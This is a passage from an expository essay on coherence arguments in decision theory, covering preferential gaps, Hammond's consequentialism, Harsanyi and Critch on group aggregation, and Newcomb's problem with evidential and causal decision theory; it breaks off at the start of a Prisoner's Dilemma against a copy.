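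Thornley grants that the complete class theorem does concern dominated policies. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. His counterexample is someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Without completeness, there is no single utility for each outcome, so the policy has no payoff vector and the theorem can't use a separating hyperplane to derive a prior.

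Thornley answers the objection that gaps expose an agent to money pumps by proposing that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose an agent may keep A or give it up for a choice between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of the others. Without the rule, it might give up A, since it does not prefer A to B, and then take A−, since it does not prefer B to A−. The rule makes it take B once it has given up A. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer, the rule never makes it act against a preference.

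Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings Thornley had criticised, replied that he would swap the incomparable goods in whichever direction completed the pump, since the agent would have no reason to object. But an agent that follows the rule would object to the last swap. Another reader found a flaw in the rule. Suppose you turn down X for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble goes badly. The rule then forbids you to trade your poor result for X−, a slightly worse version of X, even if you would much rather have X−. Thornley agreed and limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

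A reader called Lucius argued that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, and that an agent that remembers its choices and sticks to them will look as if it had complete preferences, whatever goes on inside it. This argument has some merit. Suppose someone cannot compare a holiday in the mountains with one by the sea, even when one comes with an extra $100. One year they turn down the mountains plus $100 and go to the sea. The next year they turn down the sea plus $100 and go to the mountains. If they do not mind the order, they could have had the same two holidays and $200. The rule would have prevented this if applied to both years together, but only by making them trade off mountains against sea consistently.

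Thornley accepts that after enough varied decisions such an agent must act as if its preferences were complete, but he adds that this could take a very long time or never happen. A reader suggested that until then the agent would behave as if it had picked one utility function at random from a set and stuck to it. Thornley thought this sounded right.

Several readers also objected to the title, because the theorems exist and plainly concern coherence, but that dispute is about wording. Thornley is right that the theorem assumes completeness. It derives the prior for an agent that already has complete preferences within each state.

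### Hammond's decision trees

The rule works because the agent remembers what it turned down. The economist Peter Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, has an argument for expected utility that excludes this kind of memory. He considers decision trees, which are diagrams that branch wherever the agent makes a choice, a chance event occurs or the agent learns something about the state of the world. Vasco Grilo's post *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026) contains a plain-language summary of the premises, which Claude Opus 5 drafted and Hammond approved. Three of them do most of the work:

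- Only consequences matter, so two trees that make the same consequences achievable must lead to the same acceptable ones.
- The agent treats the part of a tree still ahead of it exactly as it would if that part were the whole tree.
- The agent's rule for choosing covers every finite tree that one could build from the given consequences.

An agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it had complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence. If its choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, it maximises expected utility. The theorem also gives probabilities for the states under some further conditions, mainly that the agent ignores the state when it makes no difference to what the agent receives.

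The theorem seems to need very little to get completeness. The rule must always name at least one acceptable option, and if it names two, the theorem counts them as equally good. Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting on Grilo's post, objected that this shows only how one can represent the agent's behaviour, not that someone weighing up options ought to find them all comparable. The theorem does rule out a lasting gap, in which the agent can rank B against neither A nor A plus a dollar. If B were equally good as both, transitivity would make the dollar worthless. An agent with such a gap must therefore break one of Hammond's conditions. An agent that follows Thornley's rule breaks the condition that choices depend only on the part of the tree still ahead, because it may refuse A− (a worse version of A) after turning down A, yet accept A− in a fresh choice between B and A−.

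One could defend the agent by counting its history as part of the consequence, so that getting A− after turning down A differs from simply getting A−. Hammond's framework supports this, since consequences must include anything that matters to the agent. But then it is doubtful that every decision tree is possible. A 2022 blog post, *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, raises this problem for money pumps, which need the same outcome to appear at several points in a tree. If an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, it may include the agent's earlier choices, and then it cannot appear at more than one point.

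As a repair, the post suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about money. Such decision trees make sense for that agent, and a rule that fails for that agent is a poor candidate for a general rule. Expected utility would then be the simplest rule that passes, which is a reason to favour it but not a proof.

### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, objects that the complete class theorem starts with an agent that already has a utility function. The post's own theorem has two axioms and starts with an agent facing a scenario, which is a numbered list of actions that each lead to a lottery over a fixed, finite set of outcomes.

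Consequentialism, in the post's sense, requires the agent's choice to depend only on that list of lotteries. This is a weak condition, and even an agent that always takes the action at the top of the list satisfies it. Reflective stability concerns a retiring leader who must appoint a successor before chance picks the scenario in which the successor will act. If some candidate would bring about the same lottery as the leader would in every scenario, the leader's choice must lead to the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate. Yudkowsky uses the term similarly in *Reflective stability*. His example of an unstable agent is one that settles for any option that is good enough, because it might be content to build a successor that always wants the best.

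The proof looks at the changes to its lottery that the leader could have made but did not, such as moving some probability from an apple to a banana. It first shows that the leader never declines such a change in one scenario and the exact opposite change in another. Suppose it did. It chose lottery L when it could have had L + d, and elsewhere chose M when it could have had M − d. Now consider two successions:

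| Succession | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's two original scenarios, equally likely | Picks L and M, as the leader would: average (L + M)/2 | Picks L and M − d: average (L + M − d)/2 |
| The same, but every action in the other scenario now gives M − d | Picks L + d and gets M − d: average (L + M)/2 | Picks L, as the leader would, and gets M − d: average (L + M − d)/2 |

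The leader faces the same two lotteries in the same order in both rows. Stability requires the leader to appoint candidate 1 in the top row and candidate 2 in the bottom row. An agent whose choice depends only on the list of lotteries cannot do both.

A similar construction shows that the declined changes form a convex set. Their opposites form another convex set, disjoint from the first, so a hyperplane separates the two. The vector perpendicular to this hyperplane assigns each outcome a number, which is the leader's utility for that outcome. In every scenario, the leader's lottery has the highest expected utility. If some declined changes lie in the hyperplane, repeating the separation within it gives another set of utilities that breaks ties, and this continues until no ties remain.

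The complete class theorem takes an agent's utilities as given and uses a hyperplane to derive its probabilities. The 2026 theorem takes the probabilities as given and uses the hyperplane to derive utilities, so it does not replace the complete class theorem as an argument for having a prior.

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of the scenarios do not depend on which successor is chosen. The proof uses this assumption whenever it averages different candidates' lotteries with the same weights. Without it, even an expected utility maximiser may be unstable. Suppose the head of a company would earn 10 in a calm market and 4 in a price war, while a gentler candidate would earn 8 and 3. If the market does not react to the appointment, the head should choose someone just like themselves. But suppose competitors start a price war with probability 0.9 against a successor like the head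 and 0.1 against the gentler candidate. A successor like the head then earns 4.6 on average and the gentler candidate 7.5, so a head who maximises expected utility appoints someone who will act differently.

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* acknowledges a related difficulty. It compares appointing a successor to settling on a thought or plan that will guide one's actions after new information arrives. The comparison requires the new information to be independent of the thought, which the post says may not be a very helpful assumption, since thinking improves one's predictions.

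## Pareto improvements across people

In the proof of the complete class theorem, people can take the place of states. If Ann and Ben have to agree on one policy, the separating hyperplane gives each of them a weight in the joint decision, instead of giving each state a probability.

For example, when Ann and Ben toss a fair coin between (1,10) and (10,1), they act as if they were maximising the sum of their utilities. Demski concludes that the theorem is about compromise between different rankings of the same options.

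### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi arrived at weighted sums of utilities in 1955 from different premises. They concern lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with probabilities that everyone accepts:

- Each member of the group has preferences among lotteries and maximises expected utility.
- The group also has preferences among the same lotteries, and it too maximises expected utility.
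- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility for any outcome x is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x) + c.

To see why, suppose two lotteries give every member the same expected utility. By the third premise they are equally good for the group, so the group's expected utility depends only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each member's expected utility, and it averages the group's too, because the group also maximises expected utility. The only functions that preserve these averages are weighted sums plus a constant.

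These premises allow negative weights, because a group that wanted the opposite of whatever Ann and Ben both wanted would satisfy all three. If we also require the group to prefer every Pareto improvement, we can choose weights that are all positive.

The complete class version does not need the second premise, that the group maximises expected utility. Suppose Ann and Ben inherit a piano, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Their family thinks it equally good to give the piano to either, but would rather toss a coin. This violates the second premise, because under expected utility a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either one. But the coin toss, worth (0.5, 0.5), is undominated and maximises the equally weighted sum of utilities, so it is consistent with the complete class theorem.

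Harsanyi's stronger premise yields one set of weights for everything the group does. The complete class theorem gives weights for one policy, so it yields common weights only if the group treats all its decisions as parts of a single policy. Similarly, Treutlein (2023) argues in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that agents who cooperate without being able to communicate reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum.

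Suppose Ann can either take 3 for herself or give Ben 5, and Ben has the same choice in reverse. If each of them counts their own utility double, both take the 3, since twice 3 is more than 5. If both had given, each would have had 5 instead of 3. They make the same kind of mistake as the buyer who accepted one lot and rejected its twin.

### What sets the weights

Neither theorem determines the weights. In the comments on Demski's post, jessicata pointed out that the argument does not establish that everyone should count equally, as utilitarians normally want. Demski replied that further considerations could favour equal weights, just as they favour some priors over others.

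But equal weights are harder to define than equal probabilities. Doubling all of Ann's utilities changes none of her choices, but it halves the weight she needs for the group's decisions to stay the same. So "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone decides how many of Ann's units of utility count as much as one of Ben's, and their preferences among lotteries do not settle that. A single agent can use the same utility scale in every state, so it is natural to read its weights on states as probabilities.

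One could put everyone's utilities on a common scale, for instance by giving them all the same variance, and add them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than with no agreement, and prefers to choose the compromise by a bargaining rule such as Nash's. Even if Ann and Ben agree on equal weights, (1,10), (10,1) and every mixture of them tie for the highest total, so the weights don't determine who gets the 10.

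Demski nevertheless considers Harsanyi's theorem the best justification for utilitarianism. He concedes that the theorem concerns how a group can govern itself coherently, while utilitarianism concerns what to value. He answers that an altruist's values resemble a decision on everyone's behalf, so the altruist should approximate what would follow from the theorem if everyone's utilities were known. This seems reasonable for someone who already wants to weigh everyone's interests together, but it gives no reason to want to do so.

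### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's lotteries have probabilities that everyone accepts. In practice, people often disagree about what a policy will lead to, even if they want the same things. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what Pareto optimality requires of a machine that two parties with different beliefs build to act for them both. He hoped this would make it easier for countries to share control of a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones.

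Suppose the machine makes an observation o and then acts. By person j's own beliefs, policy π is worth

Σ over o of Pⱼ(o) × Eⱼ[Uⱼ | o, π(o)],

where Pⱼ(o) is the probability that person j gives to the observation, and the second factor is the utility that person j then expects. By the hyperplane argument, an undominated policy maximises some weighted sum of these values:

Σ over o of [ Σ over j of wⱼ × Pⱼ(o) × Eⱼ[Uⱼ | o, π(o)] ].

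Like a single Bayesian, the machine can therefore choose its best response to each observation separately. It judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs and multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what happened. Over several steps, Pⱼ becomes the probability of everything observed so far, given the actions taken so far. If everyone has the same beliefs, the probabilities are a common factor, so the weights keep their original proportions, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

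Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both parties. This condition is weaker than being undominated, and it allows one of the weights to be zero. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) requires policies to be undominated but still allows zero weights, which lets in some dominated policies. The edited version of Demski's post contains the same slip.

The main example in both papers is about a cake. Ann thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will be red and a 10 per cent chance that it will be green, and Ben thinks the reverse. Neither cares about the colour. A robot will look at the cake and then give it to one of them or split it evenly. Suppose at first that a whole cake is worth 1 and half a cake 0.5. An even split gives each of them 0.5. But if the robot gives the cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 by their own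 beliefs, so the robot should do that instead of splitting it.

Suppose Ann and Ben start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Ann's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Ben's by 0.1, which gives 0.45 and 0.05. The ratio is now 9 to 1 in Ann's favor, so the robot gives her the cake.

These utilities do not yet show that the weights have to shift. A robot that always weighted Ann and Ben equally would rate all three divisions at 0.5, so it could settle the bet by using the colour to break the tie. Critch avoids this by making half a cake worth 20 and a whole one worth 30. Each of them then values the bet at 27 and an even split at 20. With a fixed weight r for Ann and 1 − r for Ben, the robot gives everything to Ben if r is below 1/3, everything to Ann if r is above 2/3, and splits the cake in between. Even at the two thresholds, where it can break ties by colour, one of them gets no more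 than 20, so no fixed weights can give both of them 27.

With these utilities, a mild disagreement is not worth betting on. If Ann and Ben were only 60 per cent sure of their colours, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them. Equal initial weights would become 60 to 40 whichever colour appeared, and the robot would split the cake.

The weights also carry over to later decisions. Suppose there are four cakes, and Ann and Ben regard the colours as independent. After three red cakes, the ratio is 729 to 1 in Ann's favour. If the fourth is green, the ratio falls to 81 to 1, so Ann gets that cake too, although Ben was right about its colour. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and observed it settling bets between the people it served.

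Demski compares the arrangement to futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people vote on values and bet on beliefs. People who bet badly lose money in Hanson's version and a share of the vote in Critch's. In reply to a reader's question, Demski agreed that people with unusual preferences and wild beliefs would end up with no say at all, and that this might be too harsh. Giving the losers some free credit would weaken everyone's incentive to bet carefully, but someone who gets nothing from the group has no reason to cooperate with it. Critch and Russell likewise note that the parties must remain willing to honour the contract after its bets are settled.

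The result also assumes that Ann and Ben know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ann thought Ben might have peeked into the kitchen, she would take his confidence as evidence and might not want to bet.

### One belief for the whole group

Critch explains in his proof why the shifting weights resemble Bayes' rule. He imagines a weighted coin that picks either Ann or Ben. The world then works as that person believes, and that person's utilities are the ones to pursue. A Pareto-optimal machine maximises expected utility as if there were such a coin, and its shifting weights are the coin's updated probabilities. Critch admits that the coin is a fiction and that tying facts to values in this way is often considered an error.

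An ordinary Bayesian is different. It has one set of probabilities for the colour of the cake and one utility function for who gets it, and neither determines the other. To see whether a group could be like this and still take every Pareto improvement, we can write down how much each person's utility counts when the cake is each colour. With equal initial weights, Critch's rule gives:

| | Red cake | Green cake |
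|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Ben's utility | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each row shows one person's initial weight, divided between the colours according to that person's beliefs. A group can favour Ann or Ben by multiplying the rows by different amounts, but it cannot change the proportions within a row without passing up Pareto improvements.

If the group had a single belief about the colour, it would divide both rows in the same proportions. For example, a group that weighted Ann and Ben equally and thought both colours equally likely would have 0.25 in every cell. But Ann's row fits only a 90 per cent belief in red, and Ben's row fits only a 10 per cent belief. So the group can have a single belief only if one row is all zeros, in which case it copies Ann or Ben.

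This is a small case of a general problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They proved that if such a procedure adopts any belief that all the members share and always leads to a Pareto-optimal choice, then the group's beliefs must always be those of one particular member, a dictator.

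In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) considered one group with fixed preferences, rather than a procedure for every possible group, and asked whether it could have a single probability distribution and a single utility function. If the group only has to follow preferences that all its members share, the result is again a dictatorship, under some technical conditions. If it also has to take improvements that benefit some members and leave the others indifferent, there is no solution, because a group that copies one member ignores the others even when that member is indifferent.

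One of the technical conditions is that the members' utilities are independent, meaning that no member's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. The first version of the cake example violates this condition, because Ann's share and Ben's share always add up to 1. If the group weights Ann and Ben at 11 to 1, it chooses exactly like a single agent that wants Ann to have as much cake as possible and is 98 per cent sure that the cake is red. The group doesn't copy either member, but it is surer of the colour than both of them, so it is not much of a compromise. Mongin reports that some writers responded to the conflict by giving up the Pareto principle and others by giving up Bayesianism.

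### Agreeing for opposite reasons

One reason to give up the Pareto principle here is that people can agree on a policy only because their beliefs and their preferences over outcomes conflict. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. For each, winning has utility 1, calling off the duel 0, and losing, which is fatal, −5. Each believes that he will win with probability at least 85 per cent. At 85 per cent, fighting has an expected utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 for him, so both prefer to fight.

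They cannot both be right about their chances. If each had an even chance of winning, fighting would be worth −2 to each, and whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4. Following Mongin, Gilboa and colleagues call such agreement spurious unanimity. They say that society cannot justify the duel by pointing out that both gentlemen want it, but they do not say that it should be prevented.

The cake bet is open to the same objection. With Critch's utilities, the bet reduces total utility from 40 to 30 whatever the colour. Ann and Ben might reply that it is their cake and that nobody dies. That is a fair argument for letting people bet, but it doesn't show that the bet makes the group better off.

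Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a test that separates such cases from ordinary trade. A change passes if everyone prefers it and there is some belief that would still lead them all to prefer it if they all held it. Trade based on different tastes passes, because tastes cannot be mistaken. The duel fails, because fighting is worthwhile only to someone with more than a 5/6 chance of winning, and the gentlemen cannot both have that. The cake bet also fails, because each person would need more than a 2/3 chance of being right. If two partners put a venture's chance of success at 60 and 90 per cent, and both would invest at anything above 50, their investment passes despite their disagreement.

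Gilboa and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler restriction, which applies the Pareto principle only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. Under some background conditions, the group satisfies this restricted principle exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

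The second half of this result is surprising, because the condition doesn't specify how to combine conflicting beliefs. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks is equally likely to happen or not. Everyone is indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting it if the event doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, which means it also gives the event a probability of 1/2. The proof then extends this to other events, using the assumption that everyone can divide the possibilities as finely as they like.

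The weights for beliefs need not match the weights for utilities, so Ann could count for more on questions of fact and Ben on questions of value. The theorem also allows dictatorship, and without further conditions some weights could be negative. If the group gives Ann and Ben equal weight on both, it thinks the colours equally likely and splits the cake, turning down a bet they both want.

When a group averages its members' beliefs, the result can depend on whether it averages before or after learning new evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben are inspecting the factory lot from the earlier example. Ann thinks it is good with probability 0.9, Ben thinks so with probability 0.1, and the tested unit is defective. Ann's probability falls to 9/14 and Ben's to 1/46, which average about 0.33. But if the group averages first, it starts at 0.5 and falls to 1/6. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective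 uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) raises this conflict as an objection to the 2004 theorem, and notes that a recent result by Dietrich avoids it by using a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them.

Critch's rule suggests another repair. Before the test, Ann gave a defective unit a probability of 0.14 and Ben gave it 0.46. If their weights for beliefs shift in proportion to these probabilities, the weighted average of their new beliefs is exactly 1/6. Their weights for utilities can stay the same, so Ann loses influence over what the group believes but not over what it wants. But the group then no longer settles bets between its members.

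Pivato and Tchouante's second objection is that people may agree on a probability only because they know different things. Suppose a card is an ace, a king or a queen. Ann has learnt that it is not the ace, Ben has learnt that it is not the king, and each thinks the two remaining cards equally likely. Both give the queen a probability of 1/2, so both would accept a joint bet that pays each of them 2 if the card is not the queen and costs each of them 1 if it is. Since they agree on this probability, the group should accept the bet under the restricted Pareto principle. But their combined information implies that the card is the queen, so they are certain to lose.

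Their own approach treats values and beliefs as separate problems. To combine values, they apply the Pareto principle to events on which people with very different beliefs almost agree. For example, people may disagree about whether an unknown number between 0 and 1 is large or small, but hardly at all about whether its hundredth decimal digit is odd. Using a sequence of such events, they prove that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, without constraining the group's beliefs. A second principle covers choices with only two possible outcomes, which everyone ranks the same way. If everyone maximises expected utility, this principle makes the group's probabilities a weighted average of the members' probabilities, and it doesn't constrain the group's values.

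### In what sense the group is Bayesian

If Ann and Ben agree on all the probabilities and take every Pareto improvement, they will together act like a single Bayesian with those probabilities and a weighted sum of their utilities. But Ann and Ben were already Bayesians with those probabilities. The argument adds only the weights, so it cannot be a reason for anyone to have probabilities.

If the members disagree, the group can still act like a Bayesian in Critch's sense, with a prior over whose outlook is correct and a different utility function for each member's outlook. I would not count this as Bayesian behaviour in the usual sense. In general, the group cannot have one set of beliefs about the world and one set of values unless it ignores someone or turns down a change that every member wants. Doing either gives up the premise that was supposed to lead to Bayesian behaviour.

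Turning down such a change is also less strange here than for a single agent facing several states. A Pareto improvement across states is at least as good on average whichever state is actual. Both people judge the cake bet to be better, yet whatever the colour, one of them gets 0 instead of 20. If we list each combination of person and colour separately, the bet is worth (30, 0, 0, 30) and the even split (20, 20, 20, 20), so neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, and both are undominated. The bet is optimal under the weights in the table above, and the split when all four weights are 0.25.

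All these results also assume that the group's policy affects the probabilities only through the group's actions. Critch lists this assumption among the limits of his model. If others can copy or simulate a machine, they may respond to its policy before it acts, and Critch warns that its owners might unwittingly give it a policy that invites extortion.

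## When the state depends on the choice

The complete class theorem depends on premise 5, that a change of policy does not change which state is actual or how likely each state is. Ordinary decisions often violate this premise. Usually the agent can fix this by describing the states differently, but in some cases people disagree about which description is right.

### The student who would rather not study

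A student wonders whether to study for an exam. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives her these utilities:

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Studying is unpleasant, so not studying is better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails. Not studying therefore looks like a Pareto improvement, and if she uses the same probability of passing in both rows, it is the better choice whatever that probability is.

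She shouldn't use the same probability of passing for both choices, because studying raises it from 0.2 to 0.9. Studying is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Not studying is better whether she passes or fails, but it makes failing much more likely.

We can repair the table by replacing "she passes" and "she fails" with facts about how passing depends on studying. If studying never causes anyone to fail, there are three possibilities, and the probabilities in brackets match the numbers above:

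| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only if she studies (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

The expected utilities are still 0.1 and −0.6, but not studying is no longer a Pareto improvement, because it is worse in the middle column. Whether the student studies does not affect which column she is in.

The textbook distinguishes several senses in which a state can be independent of an act. Passing is logically independent of studying, since all four combinations are possible, but that is not enough. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning that the agent will perform the act doesn't change the state's probability. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. In the student's original table, passing is neither probabilistically nor causally independent of studying, so the example doesn't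 require a choice between these two senses.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented a problem in which the two tests give different answers, and Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. One box contains $1,000. A second box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the second box only if it predicted you would take that box alone. It left the box empty if it expected you to choose at random. You know all this when you choose.

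The predictor almost certainly foresaw your choice, so you will almost certainly get $1,000 if you take both boxes and $1,000,000 if you take only one. Yet the $1,000,000 is already in the box or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more.

Nozick found that people divided almost evenly, with many on each side thinking the other side silly. Benford (2010), who worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would take one box because he saw no point in fighting "a God-like being". When Martin Gardner described the problem in his *Scientific American* column, readers sent in a great many letters, which Nozick reviewed in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Among the first 148 that tried to resolve the paradox, he counted 89 for one box and 37 for both. Most of the others thought the situation impossible or inconsistent, and five proposed to cheat. Professional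 philosophers more often choose both boxes. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0 per cent chose both and 31.2 per cent chose one.

### Two tables for the same choice

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, trace the disagreement to two ways of drawing the states. One way is to let the states be the possible predictions. Treating dollars as utilities, this gives the prediction table:

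| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The other way is to ask whether the predictor is right, which gives the accuracy table:

| | Predictor is accurate | Predictor is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Both tables contain the same four outcomes and differ only in the order of the entries in the bottom row, but this changes what counts as a Pareto improvement. Taking both boxes is a Pareto improvement in the prediction table. In the accuracy table, neither act dominates the other, and if the predictor is certain to be accurate, the choice is between 1,000,000 and 1,000.

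The complete class theorem therefore gives conflicting results for the two tables. No prior makes taking one box optimal in the prediction table, but in the accuracy table it is optimal if the probability q of an accurate prediction satisfies 1,000,000q ≥ 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q), so q must be at least 0.5005. Many of Gardner's readers worked out this threshold and saw no further problem.

The theorem applies only if the columns are independent of the act. Suppose the predictor is accurate with probability q whatever you do. Then the columns of the accuracy table are probabilistically independent of the act. The million, however, is there with probability q if you take one box and 1 − q if you take both, so the columns of the prediction table are probabilistically independent of the act only when q is 1/2. In that case both tables are acceptable, and both give an average of $501,000 for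 taking both boxes and $500,000 for taking one. With a better predictor, only the accuracy table meets the condition in the probabilistic sense.

Causal independence gives the opposite result. The predictor has already made the forecast, so your choice can't influence it, but your choice does determine whether the forecast was accurate. Each side can therefore accuse the other of making the student's mistake.

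### Conditioning on the act

In the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, as Schmidtz and Wright describe it, each column has a single probability that applies to every row. The theorem has the same structure. Anyone who uses it has to find suitable columns first, since the framework cannot record that a state depends on the act.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed this restriction by giving each state a separate probability for each act. His approach led to evidential decision theory, on which the expected utility of an act a is

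EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(s, a), summed over the states s.

Here P(s | a) is the probability of s given that the agent does a. If the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, the prediction table gives 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 for taking one box, and 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000 for taking both. The accuracy table gives the same totals, as does any other table in which each cell determines everything the agent cares about. So an evidential theorist can also use the student's original table, but a Pareto improvement across its columns is a reason to act only if P(s | a) is the same for every act.

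Nozick considered this position in his 1969 essay and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young from an inherited disease, and the gene for it also gives people a scholarly temperament. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", because nothing the son does now can change who his father is. He concluded that the act must influence the state itself, and that changing our estimate of the state isn't enough.

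David Lewis made the same complaint in *Causal decision theory* (Lewis, 1988), first published in 1981, where he objected that the evidential theory recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news". The textbook gives a numerical version in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. If the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 otherwise, the expected utility is −7 for smoking and −2 for not smoking. The evidential theorist apparently has to give up smoking, although smoking is better by 1 with or without cancer.

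Evidential theorists have a good reply, called the tickle defence. If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice that desire and take it into account. Lighting a cigarette is then no further evidence of the gene, so cancer is equally probable whether or not the agent smokes, and smoking has the higher expected utility. The defence works less well in Newcomb's problem, where the prediction may track the final choice and not just an inclination the agent can feel beforehand. But many evidential theorists would not want it to work there, since they think taking one box is the right choice.

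### What would happen if

Causal theorists require the states to be causally independent of the act. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, notes that this requirement often makes no practical difference, because acts are usually evidence only for outcomes that they help to cause. In Newcomb's problem, however, the requirement leads causal theorists to use the prediction table and take both boxes.

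The textbook supports taking both boxes by imagining a friend who has seen inside the second box and wants you to get as much money as possible. Your friend will want you to take both boxes whether the second is empty or full. Since you know what the advice would be, it seems that you should follow it even without a friend to give it. The evidential theorist must also explain a strange willingness to pay to avoid information. Suppose the predictor threatens to show you what is in the second box unless you pay $100,000. Once you had looked, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and a predictor who is right about this 95 per cent of the time would leave you with $51,000 on average. Paying and then taking only the second box would leave you with $850,000 on average, so the evidential theorist pays.

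People who take one box can point out that they are the ones who nearly always leave with a million dollars, and getting money is the only aim in this problem. Causal theorists answer that the predictor gave these people better options. They were choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, while the others were choosing between $1,000 and nothing. The textbook compares taking one box to flying business class, which rich people do but which didn't make them rich. I don't think the comparison settles much. The predictor offers people better options because of how they choose, and the two sides disagree about whether that is a reason to choose the same way.

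To calculate expected utilities, causal theorists need a kind of supposition that differs from learning a fact. The textbook's example is the supposition that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If Germany had had them, Hitler would probably have used them. But if we learned that Germany did have them, we would still know that he never used any, and we would conclude that something had stopped him, perhaps sabotage. Causal theorists ask what would happen if the agent performed an act, whereas evidential theorists suppose the act as if they had learned that the agent performed it.

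Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, build their theory on sentences of this second kind, called counterfactuals. They calculate

U(a) = Σ P(if the agent did a, o would result) × u(o), summed over the outcomes o.

They call a state causally independent of a choice between two acts if it would hold after one act exactly when it would hold after the other, as Dorst reports in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*. In Newcomb's problem, the million would be there if you took one box exactly when it would be there if you took both.

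The formula can misvalue options whose outcomes depend on chance. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow considers a ticket that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so the buyer loses either $99 or $100. But suppose there is no fact about how the coin would have landed if someone had bought a ticket. Then neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true, so both have probability zero and the formula values buying the ticket at zero, the same as not buying it.

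Lewis's version avoids this. His states are dependency hypotheses, and each one is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what the agent does. He calculates

U(a) = Σ P(K) × u(a, K), summed over the dependency hypotheses K.

A dependency hypothesis may specify chances instead of definite outcomes. For the ticket, the hypothesis is that buying would give an even chance of losing $99 or $100, so the ticket is worth −$99.50. If there is always a definite fact about what each act would lead to, Lewis's formula gives the same answers as Gibbard and Harper's. The columns of the student's repaired table are dependency hypotheses that specify definite outcomes. The probability P(K) does not vary with the act, as the complete class theorem requires.

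### Playing against a copy

Predictors as good as Newcomb's are hard to find, but an agent can be in a similar position with anyone who thinks as it does. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each knows that the other is a copy. They can't communicate, and each must either cooperate or defect. An agent's payoffs are:

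| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
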